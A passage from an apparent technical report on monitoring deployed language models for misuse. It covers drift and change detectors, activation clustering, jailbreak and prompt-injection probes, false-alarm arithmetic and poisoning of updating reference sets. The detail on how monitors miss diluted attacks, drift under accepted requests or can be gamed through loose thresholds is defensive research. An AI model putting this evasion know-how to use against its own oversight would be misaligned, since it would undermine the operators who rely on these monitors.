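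An unsuitable scale or a short stream can stop these detectors from working at all. Miao, Yang and Cai (2026), in *AdaptLSTM*, applied several to the errors of a model that forecasts load on Alibaba's servers. They added artificial drift to a 301-step test stream. ADWIN never signalled, even after they rescaled the values and chose a permissive setting, and Page–Hinkley signalled once. With 301 values and δ = 0.05, the averages of the two halves of ADWIN's window would have to differ by about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1 for it to signal. To use ADWIN on distances, an operator could convert each distance to 1 if it exceeds the usual 99th percentile and to 0 otherwise.

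Two-sample tests compare whole distributions instead of averages. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test works on single numbers and measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) used it to compare the latest 100 scores from a safety classifier with a fixed reference. When the stream switched completely from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, the test detected the change after about 40 prompts on average.

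KS did much worse on diluted attacks. In Leong's simulation, it detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the traffic had shifted. CUSUM reached that rate at 4%, with a delay of about 930 items. At 12%, CUSUM took 88 items, while KS took 1,421 and detected only 55% of the changes. These delays are probably optimistic, because the simulation drew its scores from an idealised distribution and started every detector at the moment of the change. But the ranking makes sense. If 4% of a window changes, the KS gap can grow by at most 0.04, while two unchanged samples of 100 scores often differ by more than 0.1. CUSUM keeps adding up the small differences across windows.

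Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare activations directly. It uses a similarity function such as

k(x,y) = exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²)

which is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 for distant ones. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the recent sample, plus the average within the reference sample, minus twice the average between them. To set a threshold, the monitor can repeatedly shuffle items between the two samples and record how large the discrepancy becomes by chance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin found MMD tests powerful for detecting when a company had altered the model behind its interface, though they compared the models' outputs, not activations.

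Dilution weakens MMD more than it weakens a test on a well-placed cluster. If a fraction ε of recent traffic comes from an attack and the rest is ordinary, the squared discrepancy is ε² times its value for a sample made up entirely of attacks. At 1%, it is 10,000 times smaller, so the monitor needs a sample roughly 10,000 times as large to detect it equally well. In the earlier table, when a cluster's traffic doubled, the detection delay was only about 100 times as long for a cluster with 1/100 of the share. Clustering before testing can therefore help a lot if the attack falls in a cluster with little other traffic.

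### Turning distances into p-values and bets

CUSUM requires a formula for the normal distribution of distances, which an operator is unlikely to have. A conformal p-value avoids this by ranking each new distance against a calibration set of n ordinary requests:

p = (1 + number of calibration distances at least as large) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration distances are at least as large as the new one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. If the new and calibration requests are exchangeable, meaning that any order of arrival is equally likely, a p-value of 0.005 or less occurs at most 0.5% of the time. One small p-value is weak evidence that the traffic has changed, but many within a short period suggest that it has.

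E-detectors add up such evidence with a guarantee on false alarms. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) introduced them in *E-detectors* as a general framework that includes versions of CUSUM. They can be described as a series of bets. At each request, a gambler starts a new game with one unit of money and bets that the traffic has changed. Each bet multiplies the money in its game by 1 + λr, where λ is the size of the bet and r is the return. If nothing has changed, the expected return is zero or less, so no strategy makes a profit on average.

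For the network-scanning cluster, r could be 0.99 when a request falls in the cluster and −0.01 when it doesn't. With λ = 1.01, each request in the cluster doubles the money and each other request reduces it by about 1%. The average multiplier is exactly 1 when 1% of requests fall in the cluster. The logarithms of the two multipliers are 0.693 and −0.0102, the same as the CUSUM steps.

One kind of e-detector, based on a method called Shiryaev–Roberts, adds up the money from all the games:

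Mₜ = (1 + Mₜ₋₁)(1 + λₜrₜ), starting from M₀ = 0

The detector raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α. If there is no change, the average number of requests before an alarm, called the average run length, is at least 1/α. To see why, let τ be the number of requests up to the alarm. The gambler puts in one unit per request, or τ units in all. Without a change, the expected total can't exceed the expected amount put in, so E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]. Since M_τ is at least 1/α, the average run length E[τ] must be at least 1/α too. For an average of at most one false alarm per million requests, the threshold is one million.

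Shin and colleagues require that the expected return is never positive before a change, whatever came earlier. They don't assume that items are independent or follow the same distribution. They tested this on a basketball team's results, treating an average margin of −1 point or worse as normal. Their only other assumption was that no margin exceeded 80 points. With a threshold of 1,000, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team.

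### Learning which change to look for

The gambler still has to choose what to bet on, and the operator may not know which cluster will grow. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* presents a method for learning the bet from the stream. At each step, it estimates when a change might have happened and trains a classifier to distinguish items before that point from items after it. The classifier then scores the next item, which was not in its training data. The return on the bet is that score minus the average score of a fixed calibration set. If the classifier has learned only noise, its bets should make no profit on new items.

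Because the calibration set only approximates normal traffic, the guarantee holds in the limit as the set grows. In the experiments, 30 items were enough to keep the average run length at or above its target. The researchers tested three kinds of stream:

- restaurant reviews in which mentions of the atmosphere rose from 52% to 88%
- photographs in which the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, with a similar test for white crowns
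- clinical notes drafted by an AI system, before and after a known model update

The adaptive monitors generally detected these changes faster than the fixed ones. One of the fixed monitors used a score based on distance from the calibration set's centre, which is similar to a clusterer with one cluster. Monitors that used a language model to propose concepts were faster on the reviews and photographs, while those that used embeddings (numerical summaries of the text or images) were faster on the clinical notes, where the update had changed the overall structure.

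All the changes with known sizes were large, so these results don't show how the method would handle an attack that makes up 0.01% of traffic. A calibration set of 30 requests would also be far too small for rare clusters, since there is a 74% chance that it contains no requests from a cluster that makes up 1% of traffic. The experiments used text and image representations from separate models, but a similar method could use a deployed model's activations.

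### What each detector would read

Most of these detectors can read more than one quantity from a clusterer, but some combinations are more natural than others.

| Detector | Quantity to read | When it would be useful |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Share of one cluster, or rate of new clusters | The operator knows how large an increase matters |
| Page–Hinkley | Average distance to the nearest centre | Traffic slowly becomes less typical |
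| ADWIN | Share of requests that fit no cluster | The operator doesn't know how fast the change will be |
| Two-sample test | All cluster counts together, or raw activations | Several clusters change at once |
| Conformal p-values | Distance of each request | Distances follow no simple formula |
| E-detector | Any of these, if converted to a bounded value | Requests are not independent |

Suppose a monitor usually forms 5 new clusters a day and the rate rises to 10. If new clusters form independently, D is 10 log 2 − 5, or about 1.93 per day. With an average of one false alarm a year, the delay is log(365)/1.93, or about 3 days. But clusters probably form in bursts, so the threshold would have to be higher.

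Monitoring several quantities is safer than monitoring one. Leong streamed 22 prompts, with endings optimised to fool one classifier, through four classifiers. The endings pushed the target classifier's scores close to zero, where ordinary prompts already scored, so its KS monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. The same prompts raised the average score of another classifier, Llama Guard, from 0.05 to 0.78, but its monitor detected the change in only 14 of 40 runs. Similarly, an attack could increase one cluster's share without changing the average distance.

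Every detector should also read from a frozen copy of the clusters. If the centres keep moving towards new traffic, the distances shrink again, and a slow change may disappear before the detector has enough evidence. Merging or deleting micro-clusters would also make the shares jump suddenly, even when users' behaviour hasn't changed.

### Tests on hidden states

Two projects from 2026 apply tests for groups of prompts to a language model's activations, also called hidden states. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, wanted to know when a stream of jailbreak prompts starts to come from an unfamiliar attack method. Their detector, Persist-3, treats each known method as a separate group, much like a cluster with a label. It works in five steps:

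1. It reduces each prompt's activation to at most 32 dimensions with PCA.
2. It calculates a squared Mahalanobis distance to each known group, using a shrunk covariance, and converts it to a conformal p-value.
3. For each group, it averages −log p over the latest 10 prompts.
4. It keeps the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the group that best explains the window.
5. It raises an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

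When prompts come from a known group, −log p averages about 1 for that group. In one set-up, the threshold was 2.386.

Qian and colleagues used eleven attack methods and four models, holding out one method at a time. Each test stream had 1,000 prompts and switched to the held-out method at prompt 501. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches. A cumulative detector, which applied the Shiryaev–Roberts formula to the whole history, detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. When the researchers limited the cumulative detector to the latest 10 prompts, it detected only 37.7%, so most of its advantage came from adding up weak evidence over many prompts.

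Persist-3 has a lower detection rate, but each decision depends on only the latest 12 prompts, so an earlier attack method stops affecting its decisions soon after a switch. The cumulative detector can keep traces of old traffic indefinitely. This longer history is probably more useful for detecting slow misuse campaigns, but it also gives any error in the reference set more time to build up into a false alarm.

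The more a new method differed from the most similar known one, the more often it was detected (correlation 0.98). In a separate replay of stored streams, the researchers treated every prompt after an alarm as suspicious. One existing defence then intercepted 47.1% of otherwise successful attacks with Persist-3 and 49.7% with the cumulative detector, up from 39.7%.

These streams contained only attack prompts, so the results don't measure how well the method would find attacks among ordinary requests. Persist-3 would also need a redesign to do that. It averages over time before choosing the best cluster, so one cluster has to fit all 10 prompts. Ten consecutive requests to a general assistant might come from ten different clusters, and the monitor would raise alarms constantly. Choosing the best cluster for each request first, as the cumulative detector does, would avoid this.

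The short window would still be a problem. With 999 calibration requests, the smallest possible p-value is 1/1,000, so one request can contribute at most 6.9/10 = 0.69 to the average. If the other nine are typical, the average reaches only about 1.6, below the threshold of 2.386. The average would pass the threshold only if at least three of the ten requests were extremely unusual. An attack that makes up 0.1% of traffic would almost never produce such a window.

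*Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (ICML 2026) addresses a problem closer to runtime monitoring. It is motivated by evidence that repeated automated jailbreak attempts can evade even the strongest defences that inspect one exchange at a time. Its test compares a batch of hidden states with an attack-free reference, and is designed for batches in which ordinary traffic far outnumbers attacks. The test adapts to the data, unlike a fixed measure such as standard MMD, and returns the features that best reveal the difference. On a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

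The features also separated jailbreaks into two nearly independent groups, one with elaborate scaffolding around the request and one with direct prompts. The same division appeared in harmless data, so the features partly reflect how people write prompts. A clusterer might separate the same two groups, but a growing share of scaffolded prompts could mean that more developers had started using templates.

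### Where live traffic breaks the assumptions

Most of these guarantees assume that requests are independent, or at least exchangeable, until the change. The delay formula assumes independent requests, although *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the lower bound also holds for some dependent data. Persist-3 assumes independent prompts from one source between switches, and Monitoring-by-Betting assumes an independent stream. Xie considers exchangeability hard to justify for deployed language models, partly because users adapt their requests to earlier answers.

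Repeated requests from one user are the simplest violation of independence. In the CUSUM example, each request in the network-scanning cluster adds 0.693 and the threshold is 13.8, so 20 in a row always trigger an alarm. If requests were independent, the chance of any particular 20 falling in the cluster would be 0.01²⁰, which is effectively zero. But one student working through an exercise could easily send 20. Counting each account at most once an hour would prevent this false alarm, but it would also hide a single attacker who sends hundreds of requests.

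Daily cycles can weaken the guarantee even when the monitor appears to work. Suppose the operator sets the normal share at 1%, and it rises to 1.2% during European working hours. The running total still drifts downwards, but the guaranteed average run length during those hours falls from one million requests to about 1,300. The true average may be much longer, but it is no longer guaranteed to reach one million.

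The operator can use saved cluster counts to compare each hour with the same hour in previous weeks. Another option is an e-detector that treats any share up to 1.5% as normal, which covers the whole cycle without modeling it. Detection would be slower, taking about 18,000 requests instead of 3,500 to find a rise to 2%.

Launches and viral posts are harder to handle because they have no regular schedule. In the cloud services that Miao and colleagues studied, product launches could redirect traffic within hours, and viral content could cause surges within minutes. These are real changes in distribution, so even a perfect detector should flag them. The operator can record planned launches and check whether an alarm follows one, but an attacker could use a launch as cover.

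Large services have the opposite problem from rare clusters, because they collect enough data to detect trivial changes. In a million requests, the standard error of a 1% share is about 0.01 percentage points, so a rise to 1.03% is three standard errors above normal. *Test for non-negligible adverse shifts* (2021) criticises ordinary shift tests for reacting to minor differences. It proposes testing whether the new sample is substantially worse than the reference, based on how many outliers each contains. For a clusterer, this could mean ignoring any change below a minimum size, or any change that doesn't increase the number of unusual requests. The second rule would miss an attack that falls inside a familiar cluster.

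Leong tested a KS monitor whose reference was too narrow. Its false alarm rate was 4.3% on harmless prompts similar to the reference, but 23.4% on a harmless mixture that also included general conversation, code, creative writing and multi-turn exchanges. Leong recommends recalibrating on representative traffic. For a clusterer, this means replaying several weeks of past requests in their original order, so that the thresholds reflect the cycles, bursts and repeated users that a shuffled sample would hide.

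## False alarms and rare events

Chen and colleagues' clusterer caught between 26% and 68% of harmful items at a false positive rate of 5%. Suppose a much better monitor had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the coding assistant receives a million requests a day and 10 are harmful, this monitor would catch 9 and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be correct.

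### Precision when harm is rare

Let π be the base rate, R the recall and F the false positive rate. Harmful requests that raise an alarm make up a share πR of all traffic, and harmless requests that raise one make up (1 − π)F. Precision is therefore

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In the example, πR is 0.000009 and (1 − π)F is almost 0.01, so precision is 0.09%. Raising recall to 100% would add one correct alarm a day, while halving the false positive rate would remove 5,000 false ones. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, (1 − π)F must equal πR, so F must fall to about 9 in a million.

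*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this argument for systems that detect computer intrusions. It uses the example of a site with a couple of dozen users that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even with perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, only 66% of alarms would be correct. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be correct, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that point.

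The base rate in that example was an assumption, but the requirement proved hard to meet. Axelsson later compared the requirement with published test results in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The two anomaly detectors in the comparison had false positive rates at least ten times too high, while some systems that looked for known attack patterns came close to meeting the requirement. Axelsson also cited research on power stations and factories, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings are false.

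### What AUROC leaves out

Accuracy is a poor summary of a monitor for rare events, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.999% of the coding assistant's requests correctly. AUROC avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how a monitor performs at the threshold an operator has to choose. Suppose monitor A scores 90% of harmful requests above every harmless request and scores the other 10% like harmless ones. Monitor B scores every harmful request above exactly 95% of harmless requests. Both have an AUROC of 0.95, but at a false positive rate of 1%, A catches about 90% of harmful requests and B catches none.

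Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap with real probes. The main experiment used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out office tasks while an attacker plants instructions in the output of its tools. The probes read activations from Qwen2.5-7B after the agent had received a planted instruction but before it acted, and predicted whether the agent would obey. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. Gao fixed the probes and thresholds in advance and used the test set only once.

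One probe, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts. But at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Gao's main probe, which read only the last token, caught 20 of the 38 at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%. However, it raised false alarms in 18.7% of the cases that contained a safe attempt, and adding information from the text increased this to 20.0%. The calibration and test cases probably came from different distributions, because if they had come from the same one, a rate of 18.7% or more would have had only about a 0.2% chance of occurring.

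The table includes Gao's three other tests. The probes for high-stakes messages and refusals also used information from the text.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Recall at 5% setting | Recall at 10% setting | Actual false positive rate at 10% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a message is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
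| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction (average activation) | 0.922 | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction (last token) | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

At the 5% setting, activations raised recall from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes messages and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals, compared with text alone. But Gao had set a minimum recall of 80% in advance, and no monitor reached it at both settings. The AgentDojo result is less certain than the others because the test had two fewer unsafe cases than planned and used ten attempts per task, which is a stress test rather than ordinary use.

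Choosing a probe by AUROC can make the alarms worse. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao optimized a probe only for false positive rates up to 10%. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% setting rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A version designed for the 5% setting reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

*PSA*, an online post about classifiers that detect misalignment, recommends reporting recall at false positive rates of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05. This is much more informative than AUROC alone, but even a rate of 0.001 would mean 1,000 false alarms a day for the coding assistant.

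### Rare attacks and unseen tools

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how the rarity of attacks affects detectors that read an agent's tool calls instead of its activations. In the eleven earlier evaluations they reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the test samples. They trained their own detectors on AgentDrift, a synthetic set of agent sessions, and chose thresholds that caught 80% of the training attacks. They then calculated precision at lower attack rates.

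A simple classifier based on tool counts and general behaviour had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for every attack detected. At 0.1%, precision would be 0.4%. A small recurrent network, which processes tool calls in order, did better, with an AUROC of 0.936 and a precision of 23.8% at the 2% attack rate.

Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The simple classifier flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are hard to tell from attacks. At the 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard. An operator therefore can't calculate precision from the base rate alone, and a monitor tested on ordinary sessions will have lower precision on a service with many security researchers.

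To simulate new tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from the detectors. With every name hidden, the false positive rate rose from 19.2% to 65.7% for the simple classifier and from 4.5% to 73.7% for the network. The network lost its advantage over the simple classifier when about half the tool calls were unfamiliar. Much of the problem came from an "unknown tool" input that was absent from the network's training data. When the researchers replaced a random 20% of tool names with "unknown" during training, the false positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%. AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794, so the detector was missing more attacks or ranking them less well.

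A clusterer has no untrained input of this kind, since a request that mentions a new tool produces an activation like any other. The closest comparison is a detector that embedded each step with a general text encoder. Its false positive rate was 0.1% in familiar domains but rose to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three unfamiliar ones. In two other unfamiliar domains, its recall fell to 34.5% and 62.0%. New traffic can therefore cause false alarms or missed attacks, and the operator can't tell in advance which to expect.

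The detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. Both benchmarks contain superficial clues. In AgentDojo, five fixed strings appeared in 99.6% of successful attacks and in no sessions without an attack. A clusterer tested on such data could appear to isolate attacks when it had only grouped sessions by their template. A language model that judged whether each action served the user's request reached an AUROC of 0.930 without training on either benchmark, but its precision at a 2% attack rate would be only 9.6%.

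### What counts as one alarm

It also matters whether a false positive rate is per item or per task. If a monitor has n independent chances to raise an alarm during a harmless task, each with false positive rate p, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 5%, this is 22.6% for five chances, 40.1% for ten and 64.2% for twenty. Chances within a task are rarely independent. For ten chances at the same p, Gao gives limits of 5%, if the false alarms always occur together, and 50%, if they never do. The operator has to measure the rate on whole tasks, because it can't be calculated from the rate per item alone.

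Even a strict threshold produces regular false alarms if the monitor checks often. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), data is sampled every 10 seconds, so a threshold that 1 in 1,000 normal items would exceed corresponds to a false alarm about every three hours.

The false-alarm rate is usually best measured over the unit that a false alarm disrupts. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* sets thresholds for whole conversations, because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session. Lowering the target from 5% to 1% of harmless conversations flagged reduced recall from 94.1% to 80.2% for harmful conversations and from 93.1% to 65.0% for individual harmful passages. Recall is higher for conversations because one flagged passage is enough to catch a conversation.

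Change detectors need a different unit for counting false alarms, because a running total can stay above its threshold for thousands of requests. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (2026) counts each move from "no signal" to "signal" as one false alarm, however long the signal lasts, and sets the threshold to give about one false alarm per 200 normal observations. This count matches a reviewer's workload more closely than a count of every item above the threshold.

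### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

To calibrate a threshold, the operator scores m harmless units that were not used to build the monitor. The strictest threshold is the highest of these scores. Its false positive rate will exceed 5% only if all m scores fall in the lowest 95% of harmless scores, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. This probability first falls below 5% at m = 59, so the operator needs at least 59 independent harmless units to be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 5%. Gao's web-agent test had only 23, so the procedure set no threshold. Without a threshold there were no alarms, and reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

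For a rate of 9 in a million, the same calculation requires about 333,000 harmless requests. The coding assistant receives that many requests in eight hours, but nobody could check them all. An unchecked sample of that size would contain about three harmful requests on average. If it contained exactly three, the threshold would be at least as high as the highest of their scores, and a new harmful request of the same kind would have at most a 1 in 4 chance of exceeding it. Calibrating on unchecked traffic can therefore reduce recall to 25% or less without any visible error.

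A weaker guarantee on the false positive rate needs less calibration data. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set one threshold for a whole output and counted an alarm at any step as an alarm on the output. One of their methods limits the false positive rate with a chosen level of confidence. The other limits only the average rate over possible calibration sets, so any particular threshold may have a higher rate. At a 5% target, this averaging method needs at least 19 safe outputs instead of 59. It also caught more incorrect solutions on mathematics problems.

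The operator can also try to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. At a 50% false discovery rate, Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard procedure, would allow nine alarms among a million requests only if each had a conformal p-value of 4.5 in a million or less. P-values that small still require more than 220,000 calibration requests. *Beyond Validity* (2026) points out that p-values from the same calibration sample are generally dependent, so one unlucky sample can affect every alarm.

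### What happens when the clusters move

The precision formula, the arithmetic for repeated chances and the minimum of 59 units apply to any score, including the distance to a cluster. Gao's recall figures don't carry over in the same way, because they come from probes trained on labelled examples. A clusterer without labels would probably have lower recall at the same false positive rate.

The 95% confidence applies to a frozen scoring rule, such as a fixed probe, but a streaming clusterer keeps learning and so changes its rule after calibration. Suppose a request lies 2.6 units from the nearest centre, the cluster's standard deviation is 1 unit and the alarm threshold is 3 standard deviations. If a burst of very similar requests reduces the standard deviation to 0.8, the same request is 3.25 standard deviations from the centre and raises a false alarm.

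Updating only on requests that raise no alarm can make the clusters shrink. If scores follow a bell curve and the monitor excludes everything more than two standard deviations from the mean, the standard deviation of the remaining scores is 12% smaller. Applying the same rule with the new standard deviation raises the false positive rate from 4.6% to 7.9%, and further updates would raise it again.

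*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for AI agents that schedule machine maintenance, also adds new data to its history only if the data passes its check. Thresholds calibrated on separate windows of data missed their false-alarm target. Thresholds calibrated on whole histories met it, with average rates of 2.1–3.4% against a target of 5% in simulations where the calibration machines resembled the deployed ones. An operator could replay weeks of past requests with updating switched on and count the false alarms. But *ConfGuard* calibrated on 50 separate machine histories, while a language-model service has only one stream, and the weeks in it are not independent.

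Freezing the clusters between scheduled updates is simpler. The operator could release a new version each week and calibrate it on requests not used to build it. With 95% confidence that each version meets a 5% false-alarm target, up to 2.6 of the 52 versions in a year could still exceed it on average. To be 95% confident that all 52 meet the target, the operator would need 136 independent harmless units per version instead of 59. The clusters would also take up to a week to reflect new harmless traffic.

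### Causes of false alarms and the cost of reducing them

Some harmless requests score high by chance, even when neither the traffic nor the monitor has changed. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but causes the monitor to miss more harmful requests. Suppose harmless and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width, with 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate. At the coding assistant's base rate, raising the threshold until half the alarms were correct would reduce recall to about 14%. Keeping the lower threshold and adding a second-stage review avoids most of this loss, but to reach the same proportion of correct alarms, the review has to dismiss all but about 9 of the 10,000 daily false alarms. At two minutes per alarm, human reviewers would need about 42 eight-hour shifts a day.

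The operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as an alternative to acting on every signal. Suppose 1 in 100,000 accounts sends only harmful requests and the rest send only harmless ones. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, three independent alarms in a row would mean an 88% chance that the account is harmful. But the attacker would get at least two requests through before anyone acted, and only 73% of attackers would trigger an alarm on each of their first three requests.

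A harmless user whose work is new to the monitor will raise one alarm after another, so waiting doesn't help. A slightly higher threshold won't help much either if nearly every harmless request in a new language raises an alarm, as in the Swahili test. Adding reviewed examples to the reference set worked much better in that test, though its effect on recall for harmful Swahili requests is unknown.

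Another option is to set a separate threshold for each kind of traffic, since a low overall false positive rate can hide a high rate on one kind. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-only monitor had a false positive rate of 2.7% overall at the 5% setting, but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. However, each threshold needs its own calibration data, and an attacker can look for the kind of traffic with the loosest threshold.

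A threshold can also stop giving the intended false-alarm rate when the scores shift relative to it. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, a single threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless conversations flagged 0.56% of ordinary coding sessions and 19.3% of harmless sessions from a company that tests AI systems with attacks. Shire and Kim found that changes to the model can have the same effect. Such changes can also make harmful requests harder to separate from harmless ones.

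Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested fixed probes on two models after the models had been compressed or fine-tuned. Compression alone reduced AUROC by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of cases, while a common form of fine-tuning did so in 43%. Across all updates, the high-stakes probe's median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but its median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 11.7 percentage points. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, without labels, fixed the probe in all 111 cases where Duan judged that it needed repair.

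Resetting the threshold without labels is less reliable. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled sessions from an unfamiliar domain to restore each detector's earlier alarm rate. This cut the simple classifier's false positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%, but in a calculation that assumed a 2% attack rate, the recurrent network's recall fell to 12–27%. A threshold set this way also rises when attacks become more common, because the method restores the earlier alarm rate even when the extra alarms are real attacks.

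Checking a task repeatedly requires a stricter threshold for each check. To limit false alarms to 5% of tasks with ten independent checks, the operator must reduce the false alarm rate per check from 5% to about 0.5%. If the scores for harmless and harmful tasks follow bell curves of equal width, and recall was 90% before, it falls to about 64% per check. A task that looks harmful at three independent checks would still have a 95% chance of raising an alarm, so the stricter threshold mostly reduces detection of attacks that are visible at only one check.

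## Learning from live traffic when attackers adapt

Freezing the clusters for a week keeps their threshold valid for that week, but the operator still has to decide which of the week's requests to use in the next version. Without new requests, the reference set goes out of date, and harmless requests from a new product or country keep raising alarms. But if the operator uses every request, a harmful pattern can stop raising alarms just because it was common.

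### Six ways to update the reference set

Suppose one of the coding assistant's clusters has its centre at 0 and an alarm threshold of 3 units. A new kind of request then appears 4 units from the centre and makes up 30% of the requests nearest to this cluster. The operator doesn't yet know whether it is harmful.

If the reference set is frozen, neither attackers nor harmless users can change what the monitor treats as normal. Every new kind of request, including harmless ones, therefore raises an alarm for as long as the operator keeps that version.

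A sliding window keeps the latest n requests, here 10,000, and uses their average as the centre. Once the new requests fill a quarter of the window, the centre reaches 1. The new requests are then only 3 units from the centre, so the alarms stop. This takes about 8,300 requests to the cluster in total.

Decay moves the centre 1/n of the way towards each request, so old traffic gradually loses its influence. With the same n, the alarms stop after about 18,000 requests. Both policies adapt to a misuse campaign in the same way as they adapt to a new feature. With a shorter memory, such as Persist-3's ten-prompt window, a finished campaign stops affecting the monitor sooner, but the monitor also starts treating a new campaign as normal sooner.

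Another policy updates only on accepted requests, meaning those that raise no alarm. The new requests are too far from the centre for the monitor to accept, so the alarms continue. The centre can still drift gradually, because each accepted request moves it slightly and so affects which requests the monitor accepts next.

With human review, the monitor groups unusual requests, and a person reads a sample from each group before the operator adds it to the reference set. Of the policies so far, only this one uses information about harm. The review may take little work, since adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations removed most of the false alarms in the MOOD test. But a reviewer can wrongly approve a group if each request looks harmless and only the task they add up to is harmful. DenStream has no reviewer and promotes outliers automatically once they recur often enough.

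The last policy keeps a frozen copy that a person has approved alongside a copy that keeps updating. Both copies score every request, and differences between their scores are informative.

| Frozen copy | Moving copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Ordinary traffic, or harm that resembles it |
| Unusual | Unusual | A new kind of request |
| Unusual | Normal | A pattern the moving copy has learned since the last approval |
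| Normal | Unusual | An old pattern the moving copy has forgotten |

The third row is the most useful for safety because it lists the requests that the monitor has stopped flagging. The operator can review these requests by group and decide whether to approve a new frozen copy. If software replaced the frozen copy with the moving one every week without review, the comparison would reveal only changes within a week.

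### How far accepted requests can move a centre

For updates on accepted items, there is a mathematical limit on the damage. Suppose the monitor accepts a request x only if it lies within a fixed radius r of the centre c, and then updates the centre with a constant step:

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

Since x is at most r away from the centre c, one accepted request moves the centre by at most r/n. With r = 3 and n = 10,000, that is 0.0003 units. In the worst case, i accepted requests move it by i × r/n, so in this example 10,000 requests could move it by a full radius.

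Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved this result and several related ones for a monitor with a single centre. If the monitor never forgets, each new request has less influence than the one before, and i requests can move the centre by at most r × ln(1 + i/n), where n is now the number of requests in the original reference set. Moving the centre by five radii would then take at least 1.47 million requests instead of 50,000. But such a monitor is also very slow to follow harmless change.

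A sliding window is somewhat less robust than a constant step because each update also removes the oldest request, which can move the centre further in the same direction. If attackers replaced an entire window of ordinary requests, the centre could move by about 1.7 radii instead of one.

These figures assume that attackers send all the traffic. Usually, ordinary requests pull the centre back. Let ν be the attackers' share of the requests used for updates, and let D be the centre's distance from its starting point, measured in radii. On average, each update can push the centre outwards by at most ν/n, while ordinary requests pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two effects balance at

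D = ν/(1 − ν)

However long the attack lasts, the expected movement can't exceed 0.05 radii if attackers send 5% of the traffic, 0.25 radii if they send 20%, or one radius if they send 50%.

This is the reason to cap each user's share of the requests used for updates. Suppose the operator counts at most 10 requests per account in every 10,000. An attacker with 100 accounts then supplies at most 10% of them and can move the centre by an expected 0.11 radii, or 0.33 units. Without the cap, a single account that sent half the requests could move it by 3 units. The cap works only to the extent that the operator can stop one person from opening thousands of accounts.

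The operator can also cap the speed of updates, either with a larger n or a direct limit on movement. A limit of 0.05 radii per week would still let a centre move 2.6 radii in a year, so the operator also needs to limit the total distance from the last centre that a person approved. A legitimate change that reaches the total limit would have to wait for a review.

### Tests of the limit and what it assumes

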